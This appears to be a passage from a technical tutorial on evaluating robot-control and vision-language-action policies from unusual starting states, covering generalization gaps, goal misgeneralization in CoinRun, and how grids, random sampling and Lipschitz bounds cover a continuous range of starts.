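The clearest row is $\kappa = 0.3$. A policy trained on those starts scores only 4% less than the narrow policy does on its own starts, so the task is barely harder. But the narrow policy scores 74% less on the $\kappa = 0.3$ starts than on its own.

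At $\kappa = 0.5$ the narrow policy has lost 2,260 points, of which about 667 count as extra difficulty and 1,593 as failure to generalize. At $\kappa = 1$ it has lost 2,450 points, of which 1,874 count as difficulty and 575 as failure to generalize. The second term is smaller at $\kappa = 1$ because the comparison policy does badly there too, so it isn't evidence that the narrow policy generalizes better to the widest starts, where it scores almost nothing. Many of those starts may be hopeless for any policy, or TD3 may not have learned to handle them in the time it had. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to include the middle widths as well as the widest.

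Half Cheetah is the exception, because training on the test starts brought no benefit. At $\kappa = 1$, the policy trained on wide starts scored 2,001.5 and the one trained on narrow starts scored 2,117.9. This difference of about 6% may be noise, since the table gives averages without any measure of spread. If the difference is real, the policy trained on wide starts was not the best available even on those starts.

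Reda and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the robots fall. They say that Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant are naturally stable once they drop to the ground, so many different starts soon lead to similar states. Walker2D and the one-legged Hopper have no such resting position. This explanation fits Ant's results when it trains on wide starts, where it scores 3,139.4 against 3,422.3 on narrow ones. It fits less well with the Ant policy trained on narrow starts, which scores only 1,647.2 on wide ones. Stability may make wide starts easy to learn without making them easy for a policy that was not trained on them.

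In the Hopper results, the rows for $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$ are identical to the second decimal place, with 528.76 for the matched policy and 325.70 for the narrow one. Separate training runs are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so one row may be a copy of the other. Up to $\kappa = 0.4$ the figures look normal, with the narrow policy's share of the matched score falling from 79% to 56% to 40%, but at $\kappa = 0.5$ it jumps back to 62%. It seems safest to use the Hopper results only up to $\kappa = 0.4$.

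A fuller test would also run the widely trained policies from the ordinary starts. Wide training may worsen performance there, and a tester who measures only the gain in robustness would miss any such drop.

### Robot arms that start in the wrong pose

The same weakness appears in vision-language-action models, which are much larger. They take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Many of them learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but a tester can score them in the same way, counting a success as a return of 1 and a failure as 0. The average return is then the success rate.

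One common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a particular bowl and placing it on a plate. It has a standard set of starting states, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that success from these "canonical initial states" is weak evidence of what a policy does once the scene changes. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of LIBERO episodes, so the standard score no longer separates them well.

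*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the tasks in seven ways to produce 10,030 variants. Two of the seven change the physical start. One moves the arm's joints at random from their usual starting positions, by a magnitude of 0.1 to 0.5. (The paper doesn't give the unit. If it is radians, 0.5 is about 29°.) The other moves the target object or adds extra objects to the table. The remaining five change the camera position, the lighting, the background, the noise in the images or the wording of the instruction.

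In Fei and colleagues' first round of tests, ten models succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of ordinary episodes. When the arm started in a different pose, their success rates fell by 60 percentage points on average. π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and even the best of the ten, UniVLA, fell from 95.2% to 50.3%. Several models did well when extra objects were added but much worse when the target had moved. The researchers conclude that these models had memorized the target's usual position.

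Fei and colleagues sorted the benchmark's variants into five difficulty levels by how often four models succeeded, not by how far the scene had changed. Success rates for those models therefore fall from level to level by construction. To find out how far the arm can move before the policy fails, a tester needs to plot success against the size of the joint change.

Testing one change at a time can also flatter a model. Let $s_{00}$ be its success rate with neither of two changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ its success rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ its success rate with both. If each change removed a fixed share of successes regardless of the other, we would have

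$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

A model that succeeds 95% of the time ordinarily, and 57% and 76% of the time under the two changes, would then succeed 45.6% of the time under both. Fei and colleagues use a covariance that has the same sign as $s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}$, where $s_{00}$ is the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the rates with one, and $s_{11}$ is the rate with both. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on six kinds of change, including the arm's starting pose, and ran 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. The covariance was consistently negative, so the model succeeded less often under pairs of changes than its results under single changes would predict.

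### Zero-shot scores and extra training

LIBERO-Plus also comes with training data, which *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports as 14,347 episodes. Testing a model trained on the changed scenes shows how well it can learn them, whereas testing a model without that training, usually labelled "zero-shot", measures transfer to unfamiliar scenes. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes the official procedure as training on standard LIBERO data and then testing on LIBERO-Plus without any adaptation.

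Fei and colleagues supplied the comparison policy that the widening test needs by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in changed scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under changed camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed arm poses.

Newer models show that the arm poses were not just very hard. At the time, a tester could reasonably have concluded that they were, because the trained model still failed from about 70% of them and the measured failure to generalize was less than 9 points.

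*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ABot-M0 with a different language and vision model inside it. This version succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 ordinary LIBERO episodes (96.75%) and, with no extra training, in 942 of 1,550 episodes that started from a changed arm pose (60.77%), its lowest score among the seven kinds of change. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports corresponding scores of 98.1% and 48.2% for its own model, also with no extra training. The highest score for changed arm poses in these comparisons is 96.2%, from *ΔWAM* (2026), which learns to predict future video as well as actions. Its training gives extra weight to the parts of the video that respond to the robot's movements.

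| Model | Training on changed scenes | Ordinary LIBERO | Changed arm pose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, version trained on all four LIBERO suites | No | 97.6% | 21.7% | Fei and colleagues |
| The same model after extra training | Yes | Not given | 30.3% | Fei and colleagues |
| Dynin-Robotics | No | 98.1% | 48.2% | Lee and colleagues |
| ABot-M0, modified | No | 96.75% | 60.77% | Ma and colleagues |
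| ABot-M0, original | No | 98.6% | 67.9% | Lee and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Not stated | 96.9% | 77.5% | *ΔWAM* |
| X-VLA | Not stated | 98.1% | 89.7% | *ΔWAM* |
| ΔWAM | Apparently not | 98.2% | 96.2% | *ΔWAM* |

Dynin-Robotics and X-VLA have the same ordinary score, but their scores differ by more than 40 points when the arm starts in a different pose. Someone who saw only the ordinary scores would have no reason to prefer either model.

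The entry is "apparently not" because *ΔWAM* says the model trained on "the official demonstrations", which most naturally means those of standard LIBERO. The model's other scores fit that reading. It succeeds only 60.9% of the time under changed camera positions, where extra training took OpenVLA-OFT above 90%.

The paper reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for ΔWAM across all variants pooled together, but weighting its seven category scores by the numbers of variants that Ma and colleagues list gives 82.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, almost exactly the paper's 85.7%. Either a category score or the total for ΔWAM is probably wrong, or the paper used a different set of variants. The 96.2% may still be right, but it would be good to see another group reproduce it.

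If it holds up, nearly all the arm poses in the benchmark are solvable, and the earlier model's failure to generalize accounts for at least 74 points, not 9. A tester can use the best score that any policy has achieved on the same starts instead of relying on a single comparison policy.

"Zero-shot" here means only that Dynin-Robotics did not train on LIBERO-Plus. Before it trained on any LIBERO data, it trained on about 1.33 million robot runs from 48 datasets, some of which may well have included unusual arm poses. A report should list the training data used at every stage.

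These results are also averages from limited tests. Ma and colleagues ran each variant once and trained the model once, so they can't distinguish a bad start from bad luck in one episode. They did have duplicate results for 101 variants, though by accident rather than as a planned check. In only three of these pairs was one result a success and the other a failure, which hints that most outcomes would repeat.

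A model's score on one set of changed starts may not carry over to another benchmark either. *ΔWAM* also reports results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, where robots use two arms. π0.5 falls from 78.4% to 27.6% there when the robot starts differently, far below its 77.5% on LIBERO-Plus. LingBot-VA and ΔWAM have almost equal ordinary scores, 92.1% and 92.2%, but fall to 36.2% and 81.4% when the robot starts differently.

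### Taking over from another policy

Randomly moving a robot's joints can put it in a state it would never reach by itself, which makes a failure easy to dismiss. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, avoided this problem by letting one trained policy control the robot for a while and then handing control to another. They call the first policy a stranger because the second trained without it. A self-driving system faces a similar situation when it takes over from a human in the middle of a journey.

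They trained ten policies with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots, 160 in all. Each stranger ran 200 episodes, and Lan and colleagues kept the 100 with the highest returns. From each of these they picked five states, none too near the end, for 500 starts per stranger. The policy under test then took over and had to keep going for another 500 steps. It failed if the robot fell badly enough for the simulator to end the episode. (They left out Half Cheetah because its episodes never end early.)

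The stranger went on to succeed from nearly all of these states, so we know that success was possible and don't need to train a comparison policy to control for difficulty. The table gives failure rates for two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each case, the stranger and the policy under test were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in random seed.

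| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, strangers' states | PPO, own states | PPO, strangers' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2D | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Lan and colleagues observed that each policy held the simulated robot's upper body in its own fixed posture and balanced around it. A policy that took over from another first had to move the robot into its own posture, and the robot often fell during this change. Plots of the visited states showed almost no overlap between policies, even those trained with the same algorithm.

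On each robot, one of the four algorithms was a version of PPO designed to withstand small errors in what the robot observes, but it didn't reliably help. On Walker2D, policies trained with it failed on 75% to 89% of the strangers' states. Learning to handle small observation errors in familiar states evidently doesn't ensure that a policy can handle unfamiliar ones.

Ant seldom falls in this test, although its return halved in the experiment by Reda and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Lan and colleagues count only falls, and a four-legged robot can stay up while making poor progress. Lan and colleagues' starts also come from robots that are already running well, whereas Reda and colleagues used random joint angles in a different simulator. For a robot that seldom falls, a tester should look at the return as well as the failure rate.

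The results vary a lot between strangers. For SAC on the Humanoid, the mean failure rate is 38.0% with a spread of 33.9 points either way, so a test with one stranger could produce a rate far from the mean. Relay tests also cover only the states that other trained policies reach. Passing one is good evidence that a policy can take over from similar policies, but weaker evidence that it can recover after somebody pushes the robot over.

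Lan and colleagues also let SAC begin some training episodes from states it had visited earlier, with a preference for those where it expected a low return. Failures on the Humanoid from SAC strangers' states fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. The change did not reduce the average return from ordinary starts, which was 5,899, compared with 5,650 for standard SAC. However, when they added states from a single other policy, failures rose to 55.7%. They suspect that the new policy had adapted to that one stranger.

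### When the training starts fit two goals

A policy can also fail from a new start by competently doing the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) show this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but in the test it could be anywhere the player could reach.

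The trained player generally ignored the moved coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. It still dodged the enemies and obstacles on the way.

Suppose one reward function rewards reaching a coin and another rewards reaching the end of the level. If the coin is at the end of every training level, any run that earns one reward also earns the other. So for any policy, both reward functions give the same value $V^\pi(s)$ from every training start, and the same average score. Running more episodes from those starts, in training or in testing, provides no information about which of the two the policy has learned to pursue.

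Varying other features of the training starts does not help either if the one that matters stays fixed. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the same habit from 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right.

Even a little variation in that variable during training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

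Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. After training, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around the corner during training, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

A player that dies on the way and one that runs past the coin both score 0, so the return alone doesn't show which failure occurred. Langosco and colleagues separately recorded whether the player got stuck or died, and whether it reached the end without the coin. They also estimated how often a player that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident, because such hits don't show that a player was seeking the coin. Players trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than a player that couldn't see it would,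 so the coin may have had some small influence on them.

A tester also needs to record whether the policy keeps learning during the test. *CoinRun* reports a second agent that did go for the coin, but that agent had kept learning on the test levels, without any information about rewards. Its result is useful for studying adaptation but isn't comparable with the score of a fixed policy.

To find cases like these in advance, the tester can check the list of start variables for any that have only one value in training, or any two that always change together. For the LIBERO models, the scene and the instruction always changed together in training. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. They then kept the scene and asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell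 almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

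## Covering a continuous range of starts

A joint angle or a coin's position can take infinitely many values, but a tester can run only finitely many episodes. Any claim about the untested starts requires assumptions about the start set $S_0$, the starting distribution $\rho$, or how much the value $V^\pi(s)$ can change from one start to another.

The tester needs a measure of distance to judge whether two starts are close. A simple choice is to rescale every start variable to run from 0 to 1 and use ordinary straight-line distance. If every combination is possible, $S_0$ is then a unit cube with one dimension for each variable. Pendulum has $d = 2$ dimensions and Hopper has 12. The distances depend on the range the tester chooses for each variable. Doubling the range of a velocity halves the rescaled distance between any two velocities.

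### A bounded set that contains its boundary

The closed unit cube is compact, which in Euclidean space means that it is bounded and contains its boundary. Finitely many starts can therefore come within any chosen distance of every point, because a tester can divide the cube into small enough cells and run one start from each. This is impossible for an unbounded range. Cart Pole's velocities are unlimited, for example, so any finite test leaves out starts with velocities far above the highest one tested.

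Compactness also guarantees that a worst start exists, provided that the value is a continuous function of the start. Suppose that $V^\pi(s) = s$ and that $S_0$ contains every number above 0 up to and including 1. This set is not compact, and for every start in it there is a worse one. Adding 0 makes the set compact and gives it a worst start, but if the value jumps to 1 at 0, there is still no worst start. When there is none, $W$ has to mean the infimum of the values, which a tester can approach but not attain with any start.

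None of this tells the tester where the worst start is, or how many starts it will take to get near it.

### What full support promises

If $\rho$ has full support, every neighbourhood in $S_0$ has some positive probability $p$. The probability that $N$ independent starts all miss it is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so random starts eventually land in every neighbourhood. But for any fixed $N$, some neighbourhoods are so small that all $N$ starts will almost certainly miss them.

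Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, give an example in which the start set is the interval from 0 to 1 plus a single isolated point at 2. (A warehouse robot that starts either somewhere on the floor or locked in its charging dock has a start set of this kind.) If $\rho$ is uniform on the interval and ignores the isolated point, no random start ever comes within a distance of 1 of it. Suppose instead that the isolated point gets a weight $\alpha$, against 1 for the whole interval. The expected distance from the worst-covered start to its nearest tested start then goes to zero, and for large $N$ it is about

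$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}.$$

The formula is correct in the limit but useless for a budget of $N = 1{,}000$ starts. With $\alpha = 0.001$ it gives 0.0035, yet there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 starts miss the isolated point, which leaves a gap of at least 1.

Full support isn't always enough when sampled starts are used to choose a policy rather than to test a fixed one. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) addresses the general problem of using samples from a fully supported distribution to find the decision with the best worst case. It warns that the method may not converge to the right answer if the set of possible decisions is not compact. Intuitively, an unlimited supply of policies could always include one that does well from every sampled start but badly from starts in between.

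### One start has probability zero

A continuous distribution gives each individual start probability zero, even when the distribution has full support. The average score alone therefore does not limit how badly a policy can do from any particular start.

Over a continuous range of starts, even a policy with the best possible average can do worse than the best possible value from some starts. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) proves that a policy has the best average if and only if it achieves the best possible value from all starts except a set of probability zero. That set must be empty in a finite problem where every state has a positive probability of being the start, but on a square of starts it can contain a point or even a whole line.

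For example, one way to swing a pendulum up is to push in whichever direction the rod is already turning. If the controller does nothing when the rod is still, it never moves a rod that hangs straight down at rest. Gymnasium's random starts have no chance of landing on exactly that state, whereas RLForge starts every episode there. (On a computer, rounding errors may nudge the rod and hide the fault.)

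Assuming that the shortfall is continuous rules out such isolated failures and extends the finite argument to a continuous range. If a continuous shortfall is positive at one start, it is also positive in some neighbourhood of that start. With full support, that neighbourhood has positive probability, so the mean shortfall can't be zero. The argument still applies only when the mean shortfall is exactly zero.

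### The chance of missing a failing region

Most failing regions have some width. If $\rho$ gives the region probability $p$, the tester has at least a 95% chance of hitting it when $(1-p)^N \le 0.05$, or

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Policy A's failing strip has $p = 0.02$, so the tester needs 149 random starts for a 95% chance of finding it.

The probability falls quickly when failure depends on several variables. Suppose a policy fails when every variable lies within a particular fifth of its range, so the failing region is a cube of side 0.2. A uniformly drawn start falls in this cube with probability $0.2^d$. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the size of a grid certain to hit the cube. The grid uses the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each variable, because any interval of length 0.2 contains at least one of them.

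| Start variables | Probability of the failing cube | Random starts for a 95% chance of a hit | Grid starts for a certain hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 74 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 373 | 125 |
| 6 | 0.000064 | about 47,000 | 15,625 |
| 12 | 0.000000004 | about 730 million | about 244 million |

In six or more dimensions, the grid needs about a third as many starts as random sampling. With either method, the number of starts needed still grows about fivefold with each added dimension.

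A policy may also have several failing regions. For $m$ separate regions, each of probability $p$, Reznikov and Saff give the probability of missing at least one as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} (-1)^{k+1}\binom{m}{k}(1-kp)^N.$$

The alternating signs correct for cases in which the tester misses two or more regions. With ten regions of probability 0.02 each, a tester who uses 149 starts has a 95% chance of finding any particular region, but about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance of finding all ten, 263 starts are enough. A tester who stops after finding and repairing one failure may well have missed others.

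### A lower bound from a grid

So far, the tester knows nothing about a start without running it. A limit on how fast the value can change makes it possible to say something about the starts near a tested one. The value is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s')| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

for any two starts in $S_0$. With $L = 5$, for instance, moving the start by 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.05.

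Suppose that every start in $S_0$ lies within a distance $h$ of some tested start. Take any start $s$, and let $s'$ be the nearest tested one. The value at $s$ can be at most $Lh$ lower than the value at $s'$, which is itself no lower than the lowest tested value. Since this works for every $s$,

$$W(\pi) \ge \min_{\text{tested } s'} V^\pi(s') - Lh.$$

This bound covers every start, unlike a detection probability. It requires the true value at each tested start, so if chance affects the episodes, the tester also has to allow for the error in each estimate.

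With 50 values per variable, placed at the centres of 50 equal intervals, the points farthest from any tested start are the corners of the cells, at a distance of $h = 0.01\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions this takes 2,500 starts and gives $h = 0.014$. If $L = 5$ and the lowest tested value is 0.80, no start has a value below 0.73. In six dimensions the same spacing takes about $1.6\times10^{10}$ starts, which would take about six months to run at a thousand episodes a second, and the larger $h$ weakens the bound to 0.68.

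### Grids, random starts and the designs between them

Rearranging the starts can reduce $h$, but Reznikov and Saff point out that no arrangement of $N$ points can bring the largest gap below a constant times $N^{-1/d}$. For a unit cube, this is because the balls of radius $h$ around the tested starts have to cover the whole cube, so their total volume $N v_d h^d$ must be at least 1, where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions ($v_2 = 3.14$, $v_6 = 5.17$).

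For uniform random starts in a cube with $d \ge 2$, they prove that the expected largest gap approaches

$$\left(\frac{2^{d-1}}{d\,v_d}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The table shows the results of both formulas for the two grids. The figures for random starts are approximate because their formula is exact only in the limit.

| Design | Largest gap, 2,500 starts in 2 dimensions | Largest gap, $1.6\times10^{10}$ starts in 6 dimensions |
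|---|---|---|
| Best that any design could do | at least 0.011 | at least 0.015 |
| Grid of cell centres | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Uniform random | about 0.032 | about 0.034 |

In two dimensions, the largest gap left by random starts is more than twice as wide as the grid's, but in six it is only about 40% wider. The boundary makes random coverage worse in high dimensions because a ball centred near an edge of the cube lies mostly outside it. In six dimensions, this effect widens the largest gap by about a third.

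The volume argument also shows when a Lipschitz bound isn't worth attempting. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, $L = 5$, and the starts vary in six dimensions. Getting $Lh$ below 1 then takes at least 3,000 starts, wherever they are placed, and getting it down to 0.1 takes at least 3 billion.

Most tests in many dimensions can't cover every combination of values, but they can cover each variable well. Grids do this poorly. A grid of 64 starts in six dimensions has only two values per variable. If a policy fails whenever one joint is in a particular 2% of its range, whatever the other variables are, the grid finds the failure only if one of its two values for that joint falls in that 2%.

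Latin hypercube sampling avoids this weakness. To place 100 starts, the tester divides every axis into 100 equal intervals and pairs the intervals at random across axes, using each interval exactly once. This design is certain to find the failure, whereas 100 random starts miss it 13% of the time. It loses this advantage when a failure depends on a combination of variables. The random pairing can even put all the starts along one diagonal, although better versions of the method reject such pairings.

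A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which later points fall in the gaps between earlier ones. In two dimensions, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid contains exactly one of the first 256 points, as does each of 256 thin strips along either axis. In six dimensions, the points cover combinations of all the variables less evenly unless the list is very long. A tester who wants more starts can continue the list, while a finer grid usually means starting over.

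For one or two variables, and perhaps three, a grid seems the best choice, because its $h$ is known and its results can be plotted. With more variables, a Sobol or Latin hypercube design is a sensible way to look for failures. Independent random starts cover the range least evenly of the four designs, but they are the ones for which the formula $(1-p)^N$ and the usual confidence statements hold without further assumptions.

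### From an average to a single start

Testers often know little more than the average score or the share of starts that pass. If they also know a Lipschitz constant for the score, they can use either figure to bound the score from the worst start.

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) is about optimization under uncertainty, but its argument also applies to pass rates. Suppose the policy scores below a threshold $\tau$ from at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of starts. If it scored below $\tau - Lr$ from some start, it would also score below $\tau$ from every start within $r$ of that one. So if every ball of radius $r$ has a probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the policy must score at least $\tau - Lr$ from every start.

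The balls at the corners have the lowest probability. On the unit square with uniform starts, only a quarter of a corner ball is inside, so its probability is $\pi r^2/4$. With $L = 5$ and at most one start in 1,000 scoring below 0.80, the worst start scores at least 0.62. In six dimensions, only 1/64 of a corner ball's volume is inside the cube, and the same pass rate gives an allowance of 2.4, which is too large to give a useful bound. Guaranteeing 0.62 again would require that at most about one start in 6 billion score below 0.80. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that the number of samples their method needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

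The argument from the average is similar. Suppose that the shortfall is Lipschitz with constant $L$, that its mean is $\delta$, and that the density of $\rho$ is at least $c$ everywhere in $S_0$. Let $M$ be the largest shortfall. At a distance $r$ from the start where it occurs, the shortfall is still at least $M - Lr$. The graph of the shortfall therefore lies above a cone of height $M$ whose base is a ball of radius $M/L$. If that ball fits inside $S_0$, the cone alone contributes

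$$c\int_0^{M/L} (M - Lr)\, d\,v_d\, r^{d-1}\,dr = \frac{c\,v_d\,M^{d+1}}{(d+1)\,L^d}$$

to the mean. (The factor $d\,v_d\,r^{d-1}$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius $r$.) Since the shortfall is never negative, this can't exceed $\delta$, and so

$$M^{d+1} \le \frac{(d+1)\,L^d\,\delta}{c\,v_d}.$$

On the unit cube with uniform starts, $c = 1$. Take $L = 5$ and a mean shortfall of 0.01, which would look excellent in most reports. For $d = 2$, the worst shortfall is at most 0.62. For $d = 6$, the formula gives a bound of 2.15, which is uninformative when scores lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a worst shortfall of at most 0.5 in six dimensions, the mean would have to be below about 0.0000004.

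Those figures apply only if the worst start is at least $M/L$ from the boundary. At a corner, only $1/2^d$ of the cone's base is inside $S_0$, so the right-hand side grows by a factor of $2^d$. In two dimensions, the limit on the worst shortfall rises from 0.62 to 0.98, so a policy with a mean shortfall of 0.01 could fail almost completely from a corner, even with $L = 5$. Testing the corners directly makes sense, at least when there are few variables. A start set with six variables has 64 corners, and Hopper's, with 12, has 4,096.

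### Where smoothness fails

All of these bounds require a value for $L$, which is often hard to justify. The steepest slope between any two tested starts gives only a lower bound on $L$. If policy A's failing strip falls between two grid points, every measured slope is zero, but the policy's true value jumps from 0.95 to 0, so no finite $L$ exists. A reliable value for $L$ has to come from an analysis of the policy and the system.

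Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, work out what that analysis needs. Hold the policy fixed and run two episodes from nearby starts. Suppose that the expected distance between them grows by at most a factor $K$ per step, and that rewards differ by at most $C$ per unit of distance. After $t$ steps the rewards then differ by at most $CK^t$ times the initial distance. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

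$$L = C\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma K)^t = \frac{C}{1-\gamma K},$$

provided that $K < 1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two episodes may move apart by no more than about 1% per step. At half a per cent per step, $L$ is already 198 times $C$.

If $K$ is greater than $1/\gamma$, this argument gives no finite $L$. On a bounded set of states, Harder and Peitz still get a weaker property, Hölder continuity, which means that the value changes by at most a constant times $\|s-s'\|^\beta$, with $\beta = \ln(1/\gamma)/\ln K$. At $K = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta$ is about 0.105. To halve the allowance for untested starts, the tester would have to make the grid about 700 times finer, which in two dimensions requires about half a million times as many starts.

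If episodes end after 200 steps, the sum is finite, but $L$ is still too large to be useful in practice. For $K = 1.1$, it is about 290 million times $C$.

The value function can be this steep even in a very simple system. Harder and Peitz study the rule $x \to x^{1.5}$ on the interval from 0 to 1. A state at exactly 1 stays there forever, while any lower state moves towards 0. If the reward is $1 - x$ per step, the reverse of theirs, and $\gamma = 0.99$, a start at 1 has a value of 0 and a start at 0.99 has a value of about 90 out of a possible 100. The value is continuous, so there is no jump for the tester to notice. A tester using a 50-point grid whose last point is 0.99 would still find a worst score of about 90.

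It is uncertain how common this is in robot control. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate, with the distance between them growing roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$. According to *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), the largest exponent is typically positive in many continuous-control environments. $L$ can still be finite if this exponent is below $-\ln\gamma$, which is about 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same threshold for a related property, how smoothly the score changes when training adjusts the policy. Above the threshold, the score can be a fractal, which is rough at every scale. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) attributes this roughness to the model itself, not to numerical or statistical error, so a more accurate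 simulator wouldn't remove it.

In many tasks, the return also jumps between neighboring starts. Two Hopper episodes may be nearly identical until one reaches the limit on the torso's angle and ends, while the other recovers and earns rewards for hundreds more steps. A foot that just catches the edge of a step can have the same effect. In Mountain Car, a policy has only three actions and has to switch from one to another somewhere, so the car may move in opposite directions from two starts on either side of the switch.

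With $\gamma = 1$ and a deterministic policy, the return in Mountain Car is always a whole number of steps, so the value can't be continuous unless it is constant. A jump of one step matters little. If the tester knows that jumps add at most $J$ to the difference between nearby values, the grid bound still works with $Lh + J$ in place of $Lh$. The bound becomes useless when one start reaches the flag and a nearby start doesn't.

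A continuous range of starts is hardest to cover when the task is all-or-nothing. In *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies*, Jung, Wehenkel and colleagues (2012) include a task in which a two-link robot, the acrobot, must swing up into a handstand. They say that there is no partial solution. Policies that balance the robot score above 10,000, while those that don't score in the low thousands at most. To succeed, the robot must reach a tiny region of states from which a balancing controller can take over. A policy's value therefore probably changes sharply wherever a small change in the starting state decides whether the robot reaches that region.

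Noise can remove such cliffs. Harder and Peitz prove that if the state receives a little Gaussian noise at every step, and the reward is bounded and differentiable, the value becomes differentiable. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, their formula for the gradient implies that the part of the slope that comes from future rewards is at most about $0.4\gamma/\sigma$ in any direction, which is about 40 for $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. This limit applies to the noisy system, so a tester who adds noise just to get a finite $L$ has proved something about a different task.

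### Maps of performance over starts

When the start has two variables, the tester can plot the result from every start on a grid. Jung and colleagues did this for a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift the rod in one swing. They trained three kinds of policy from a single start, with the rod hanging straight down at rest. The first, a look-ahead tree policy, simulates a limited number of possible futures before each action, and training determines which ones it explores. The other two choose actions directly, one with a neural network and the other with a set of radial basis functions, each associated with an action for states near its centre.

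From the training start, the neural network scored 89.9, only slightly below the tree policy's 93.2, and the radial basis functions scored 73.4. The researchers then varied the starting angle and velocity over the whole range. This pendulum is simple enough that they could compute an optimal policy, so they plotted how far each policy fell short of the optimum from each start, rather than its raw score.

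The tree policy, here limited to expanding 20 nodes per decision, had almost no shortfall over large parts of the map. The other two sometimes had comparatively large shortfalls even from starts close to the one they had trained on. Because the map shows shortfalls, harder starts can't explain the difference.

The tree policy's main weak area was around an angle of $\pi$ and a velocity of 0. Jung and colleagues give the training start as an angle of $-\pi$ and a velocity of 0, which is the same physical position, so the weak area is right next to the training start even though the two are at opposite edges of the map. A policy that receives the angle as a plain number may act very differently on the two sides. When a variable wraps around like this, the tester should measure distances across the join and check both sides of it.

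A tester who makes such a map should plot each tested cell as a block of a single colour, because smooth shading between grid points assumes the continuity that the tester is trying to check. On a 50 by 50 map of this pendulum, each cell would span about 0.13 radians and 0.4 radians per second, and a failing region smaller than that could lie entirely between the tested points.

A starting state with more variables has to be mapped in slices, each varying two variables and holding the others at their usual values. Six variables make 15 pairs, so mapping every pair on a 50 by 50 grid takes 37,500 starts, which is a practical number to run. These maps reveal failures that depend on one or two variables near the usual start, but they miss failures that need three unusual values at once.

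Jung and colleagues tested even less of the space in their six-variable task, choosing drug doses for a simulated HIV patient. They said they could not sample its starts exhaustively, so they changed one variable at a time, multiplying it by factors from 0.1 to 10. The tree policy always scored above 3 billion, while the other two kinds of policy scored around 1 billion at best. This is good evidence that the tree policy is robust to changes in a single variable. But the tested starts form only six lines through a six-dimensional space, and combined changes may do more harm than the single ones suggest, as they did for OpenVLA-OFT.

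The HIV results are also raw scores, with no optimal policy for comparison. The policy appeared to improve when the researchers increased the sixth variable, the number of immune response cells, but the reward in this task rises with that number, so the patient started out healthier. A comparison policy, as in the widening test, would show how much of the gain came from the easier starts.

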